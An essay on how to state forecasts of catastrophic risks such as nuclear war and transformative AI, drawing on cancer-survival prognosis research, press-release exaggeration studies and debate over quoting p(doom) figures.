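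The middle estimates were right on average, since half of the patients lived at least that long, but they were poor for individuals. Only 29% came within a third of the patient's actual survival time. But 61% of patients lived between half and double their estimate, 4% lived no more than a sixth of it, and 6% lived at least three to four times as long. A curve with a constant death rate fitted the whole group closely, which surprised the researchers because the patients had many kinds of cancer.

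Stockler and his co-authors concluded that doctors should give ranges based on simple multiples of the median. They warned that patients often hear a single number as a limit, and imagined a patient who says that a year ago the last doctor gave them six months. Readers who treat Gross's 35 years as a deadline make the same mistake.

The next table applies the multiples to nuclear war. The third column assumes a constant 2% chance of war each year, which gives a median time until war of 34 years. The last column is for a forecaster who thinks annual chances of 0.2% and 2% are equally likely, which gives a median of about 90 years.

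| Possible waits | Rule of thumb | Constant 2% a year | Either 0.2% or 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth | Under a sixth of the median | Under 5 years | Under 10 years |
| Middle half | Half to double the median | 14 to 69 years | 29 to 347 years |
| Longest tenth | Over three to four times the median | Over 114 years | Over 804 years |

For a constant risk of 2% a year, the rule puts the shortest tenth of waiting times below about 6 years, the middle half between 17 and 69 years, and the longest tenth above a limit of 103 to 137 years. These are close enough to the exact figures for most purposes. Using the exact figures, Gross could have said that there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war within about five years, a 50% chance that it comes between 14 and 69 years from now, and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 114 years.

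The rule works badly when the forecaster is unsure of the rate. For one such forecast with a median of 90 years, it puts the middle half of outcomes between 45 and 180 years, but the true range is 29 to 347. Oncologists had a similar problem with newer treatments. In *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the multiples on 15 trials, using a quarter of the median as the worst-case limit. For immunotherapy, that limit was inaccurate in all ten patient groups where they could check it, because more people died early than the rule predicted.

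Stockler's team pointed out that a varied group of patients produces a survival curve that is steep at first and flat later. A forecast that mixes a high rate with a low one has the same shape. For immunotherapy, Smith-Uffen and colleagues advise doctors to give the percentage of patients alive after one, two and five years. The risk of nuclear war is also better given as a chance over a stated period, because nobody knows the rate.

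Patients seem to like having a range. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022), oncologists gave 222 patients a worst case, a most likely range and a best case. Of the patients who answered the question, 91% found the explanation helpful, although 41% also said it upset them. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 88% of 505 people with experience of cancer preferred three scenarios and 5% preferred a single median.

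These patients had asked for numbers, and the 2022 trial had no comparison group that received only a median. It also measured whether people found the ranges helpful, not whether they understood them. A bigger limitation for nuclear war is that forecasters can't check their medians against outcomes the way doctors can. The multiples give a realistic range around a median but can't make the median more accurate.

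### Rewriting "you have about 35 years"

A newspaper could have reported Gross's estimate like this:

> The physicist David Gross roughly estimates the chance of a nuclear war at 2% a year. If present policies continue and the risk stays at that level, the chance is about 18% over the next ten years and 51% over the next 35. Martin Hellman, who has studied the question since 2008, puts the risk between 0.3% and 3% a year.

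Each change protects something that at least one real report lost.

| Change | What it protects |
|---|---|
| "A nuclear war" replaces "you have" | The event: many people could survive a nuclear war |
| The 2% comes first | The original estimate, which readers can use to check everything else |
| "A 51% chance within 35" years | The statistic: 35 years is roughly the median, neither an average nor a deadline |
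| "If present policies continue" | The fact that governments can change the risk |
| "And the risk stays at that level" | The constant-rate assumption |
| "Roughly estimates", with a name | The source, and how firmly he holds the view |
| Hellman's range | The disagreement: his figures imply anything from 3% to 26% over ten years |

Unchanged policies don't imply a constant annual risk. Gross thought the danger was rising, so present policies might well produce a higher risk in ten years than they do now. A writer with room for only one condition should keep the one about policy and give only the annual figure, because "2% a year" doesn't cover later decades and so doesn't depend on a constant rate. A workable headline would be "Nuclear war risk is 2% a year on current policies, physicist estimates", which is two words longer than Slashdot's headline about humankind not surviving another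 50 years.

A condition is safest in the same sentence as the number, because an editor can then remove it only by rewriting the sentence. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, an interview study, found that press officers cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared. Journalists, however, have often pointed out that readers are unlikely to finish an article.

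No experiment has directly compared stating an assumption beside a catastrophe estimate with stating it further down in the text. The nearest evidence is from the study of climate phrases, in which readers understood "very unlikely" better when the sentence included the numerical range than when they had to click to see it.

Readers may overlook a condition attached to a number with "if". Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* that people might pay less attention to a caveat in a clause beginning "although" than to one with its own sentence. They did not test this, and "if" may work differently from "although". A writer who worries about it can put the condition beside the number and then repeat it in its own sentence, such as "Governments could lower this risk."

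### A range of dates for policymakers

AI forecasters have more trouble avoiding dates, since the date is usually what people want to know. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should adopt broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones, because well-informed experts still disagree. When readers asked how to explain this to people who don't think in probability distributions, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

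Ord's sentence is short, and it gives two dates, which are much harder to mistake for a deadline than one. Its weak point is "can't rule out", which could mean 1% or 40%. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030 at the time, so the phrase badly understates his view. An official who hears it might reasonably decide to plan for the 2030s.

Percentages fix this but make the sentence longer. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, divided by US presidential term, gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. An official can see at once which administration would probably have to deal with the problem, though four numbers are a lot for a conversation. The figures also need a date, because forecasts change. By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, more than a year before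 the current term ends.

For a wider audience, a forecaster could give the middle half of the distribution, with a one in four chance on each side. American colleges report their students' admission test scores this way, so many families already use such ranges.

### What a press release can do

Much of the exaggeration that scientists often blame on journalists begins in press releases from the scientists' own universities. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did.

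| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Presenting a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerating didn't clearly win the universities more coverage. For each kind of exaggeration, journalists covered exaggerated releases about 7 percentage points more often than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures also don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since journalists might have overstated exciting results on their own. But reporters short of time often copy from releases, so the releases are the most likely explanation.

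Caveats also pass from press releases into the news, but they are much rarer. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) studied a larger sample, which added releases from medical and scientific journals, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. They found caveats in only 14–15% of the releases where one would have been relevant. The odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times higher if the release included one.

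*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested caveats in a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health-related releases before publication. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, such as a warning that it was only observational. The press offices could accept, edit or reject this. The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories.

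Such a statement appeared in 20% of news stories when the published release included one, and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. This large difference comes from grouping releases by their final content, which loses the benefit of randomisation. In the randomised comparison, the statement appeared in 15% of stories from the group with suggestions and 10% of those from the group without, a difference that is not statistically significant.

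The trial was hampered because many press offices had started adding caveats themselves and rejected about four in ten of the researchers' suggestions. As a result, about 40% of releases in one group contained the statement, compared with 17% in the other. If a fifth of news stories repeat a statement when the release contains one, a 23-percentage-point gap between the releases should produce a gap of about 5 points in the news. The trial found a gap of that size but was too small to distinguish it from chance.

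Caveats did not put journalists off. News organisations covered 53% of the releases in the group with suggestions and 56% in the other, and releases that contained the statement were covered slightly more often than those without it. But even on the more favourable comparison, four out of five news stories left the caveat out. A forecaster should therefore make sure the number still makes sense without it, which is another reason to prefer "2% a year" to "35 years".

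In experiments by Bott and colleagues, online volunteers read short science stories and rated the researchers' confidence from 0 to 100. A general call for more research lowered the rating by about 14 points, and a specific explanation of the problem lowered it by about 19. Neither caveat made the stories less interesting. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students were as willing to choose press releases with caveats as those without.

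In one of the experiments, though, the researchers added sentences that began "One caveat to the findings" but went on to describe something irrelevant. These also lowered the rating, by about 6 points, so readers evidently respond to the presence of a caveat as well as its content. Calling an estimate "crude" may therefore make people trust it a little less without telling them it assumes that the rate is constant or that everyone would die.

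Social media users share posts about research slightly less often when the posts express uncertainty. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used software to score the certainty of more than two million posts about research on Twitter, now X. When a post was one standard deviation less certain than the same person's usual posts, others shared it about 4% less often. In an experiment with 292 people, participants also trusted uncertain messages less and were less willing to share them.

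A 4% loss is small in exchange for a more accurate message. The experiment also compared extremes, such as a study that "unequivocally demonstrates" an effect and one that "suggests" it "might potentially" exist. A precise number with one condition attached is much less vague than the second wording.

Press offices and newsrooms can change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases with overstatements fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their first study. The fall may have had other causes, and the news stories showed no significant improvement. Improvements also may not last. Fiscutean and Rosu found that general news outlets expressed more scientific uncertainty early in the COVID-19 pandemic but had returned to their old level by the time it was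 declared over, while specialist science publications maintained the increase.

All the trials concerned health research, where the usual caveat is that correlation may not mean causation. Estimates of catastrophe often reach the public without a press release. Gross was answering a question in an interview, so no press officer could have added the missing assumptions. Scientists who expect that question should prepare a sentence that states their assumptions.

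### Titles, displays and corrections

More people will see a forecast's title than anything else in it, so the title should make sense to someone who reads nothing more, and a bare year does not. Eli Lifland has defended naming a scenario after its most likely year, as long as the year is not at the extreme end of the forecast and the authors are open about what it represents. This is reasonable for a story, which has to be set at some time. But the explanation of the year has to be in the subtitle, where a headline writer will see it, such as "a scenario set in our most likely year; our median is later".

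The AI Futures Project's interactive website showed Lifland's forecast by default. After newspapers mistook it for Kokotajlo's, the project changed the default. A better default would show the spread of possible dates before any single date. It would also put the forecaster's name and the date of the forecast inside the image, because any explanation in the margin is lost when people share screenshots.

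Anyone who expects to revise an estimate should also keep a public table of past ones, listing the date, the event, the statistic and the reason for each change. The reason matters most, because a new number may reflect only a new definition. With such a table in January 2026, journalists could have compared Kokotajlo's old median with his new one.

Testing a statement on readers takes little effort and catches mistakes that experts no longer notice. A forecaster can show a draft to 20 people outside the field and ask what event it describes, how likely the event is in the next ten years, and whether anyone could prevent it. If one reader in ten would misunderstand the statement in a particular way, the chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. One confused reader is often enough to show which words caused the mistake, though the test can't measure how common it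 is.

The 2022 paper about three scenarios for cancer patients was first published with part of its main example missing, so it gave the best case for a median of 12 months, "36 months or longer", as the worst case. Nahm and colleagues published a correction in May 2024, almost two years later. The online paper now has the right sentence, but anyone who read it in 2022 would have had to come across a separate notice to learn of the mistake.

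Corrections may not reach the people who read the original story, and there is hardly any evidence about how many of them do see the correction. For example, a story that asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit the Moon was published months after NASA had ruled out an impact.

Even people who see a correction may keep relying on the original claim. Bott and colleagues summarise experiments in which everyone sees the correction. In a typical one, people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire and then, a few sentences later, that the closet was empty. When asked what caused the fire, many still mention the cylinders. These corrections came within seconds, and one that arrives months later will probably be less effective.

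A forecaster can still make a correction more effective by editing the original page, which helps everyone who follows an old link, and by writing directly to the outlets that repeated the error, which may then edit their stories. The correction should also give the right figure in a form that people can copy. "The 35 years is a median; at 2% a year the average wait would be 50" is more useful to a journalist than a complaint that the coverage was misleading. But corrections seem to achieve little, so a forecaster's time is probably better spent testing the first version before publishing it.

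### Whether to give a number at all

Some people think the best solution is to stop exchanging these numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic writers about AI, yet he dislikes p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his objections. He argues that the probability should depend on what people do about the danger, and a single figure leaves this out. People with the same number may also have completely different reasons for it. The numbers are rough, most people have no training in giving probabilities, and forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. In his view, people have also come to use the number like "some sort of weird astrological sign", as a badge of identity.

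Others in the discussion add that "doom" is undefined, which one commenter considers the biggest problem. The lack of a time period is just as serious for a policymaker, because a 20% risk over the next five years calls for different action from a 20% risk over two centuries.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction than for a percentage. To answer, they have to think about how the danger works, and a government can learn from the answer what they want it to do. The answers can also show that people disagree about more than a percentage, as when one person says "an international halt to development" and another says "nothing".

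But the question is hard to answer. One commenter asks whether the policy would be an international treaty, a national regulation, or the conduct of a few companies. Several measures might be enough together when none is enough alone. Another points out that no policy reduces the risk to zero, so the answer depends on whether "prevent" means a remaining risk of 50%, 10% or 1%. A third finds this objection pedantic, since we can say that a new hinge will fix a door without giving a probability. But another commenter observes that nobody in 1920 could have named the policy that would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years, and AI is closer to that case than to the door.

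If people need a probability to say what "prevent" means, they can't do without numbers entirely. Replacing numbers with words would also hide disagreements, because people mean different things by "probably" or "very unlikely", as the studies of the climate panel's phrases confirmed. The post therefore recommends giving a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%". Other people can also use numbers to check whether someone's views are consistent.

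Yudkowsky's strongest objection is about policy, and a forecaster can answer it by giving two probabilities instead of one. For example, three advisers could estimate the chance of an AI takeover by 2050 both with and without a treaty that limits development.

| Adviser | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| B | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| C | 6% | 1% | 5 points |

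A and B have the same p(doom), but only A thinks the treaty is worth much. C's p(doom) is less than a third of B's, yet C has a better reason than B to sign. A minister who heard only the figures in the first column would put A and B on the same side, and one who heard only "I support a treaty" would miss the difference between A and C.

Two numbers are also easier to misquote than one. The post recommends separating the overall risk from the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present methods. A commenter replies that others will then quote the conditional figure as the overall risk. The danger is real, because headlines about AI forecasts have already dropped such conditions. Giving both figures in one sentence at least makes the condition harder to overlook, because the reader has to know why there are two.

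Experts can still be right to refuse to give a number. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't very confident in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. A person in that position can describe how the danger might arise and which policies would reduce it, as the International AI Safety Report largely does. Someone who has a number in mind and relies on it to argue for a policy has less excuse for keeping it private. Others can't challenge an estimate they haven't heard, and they may guess a much higher or lower one from the speaker's tone.
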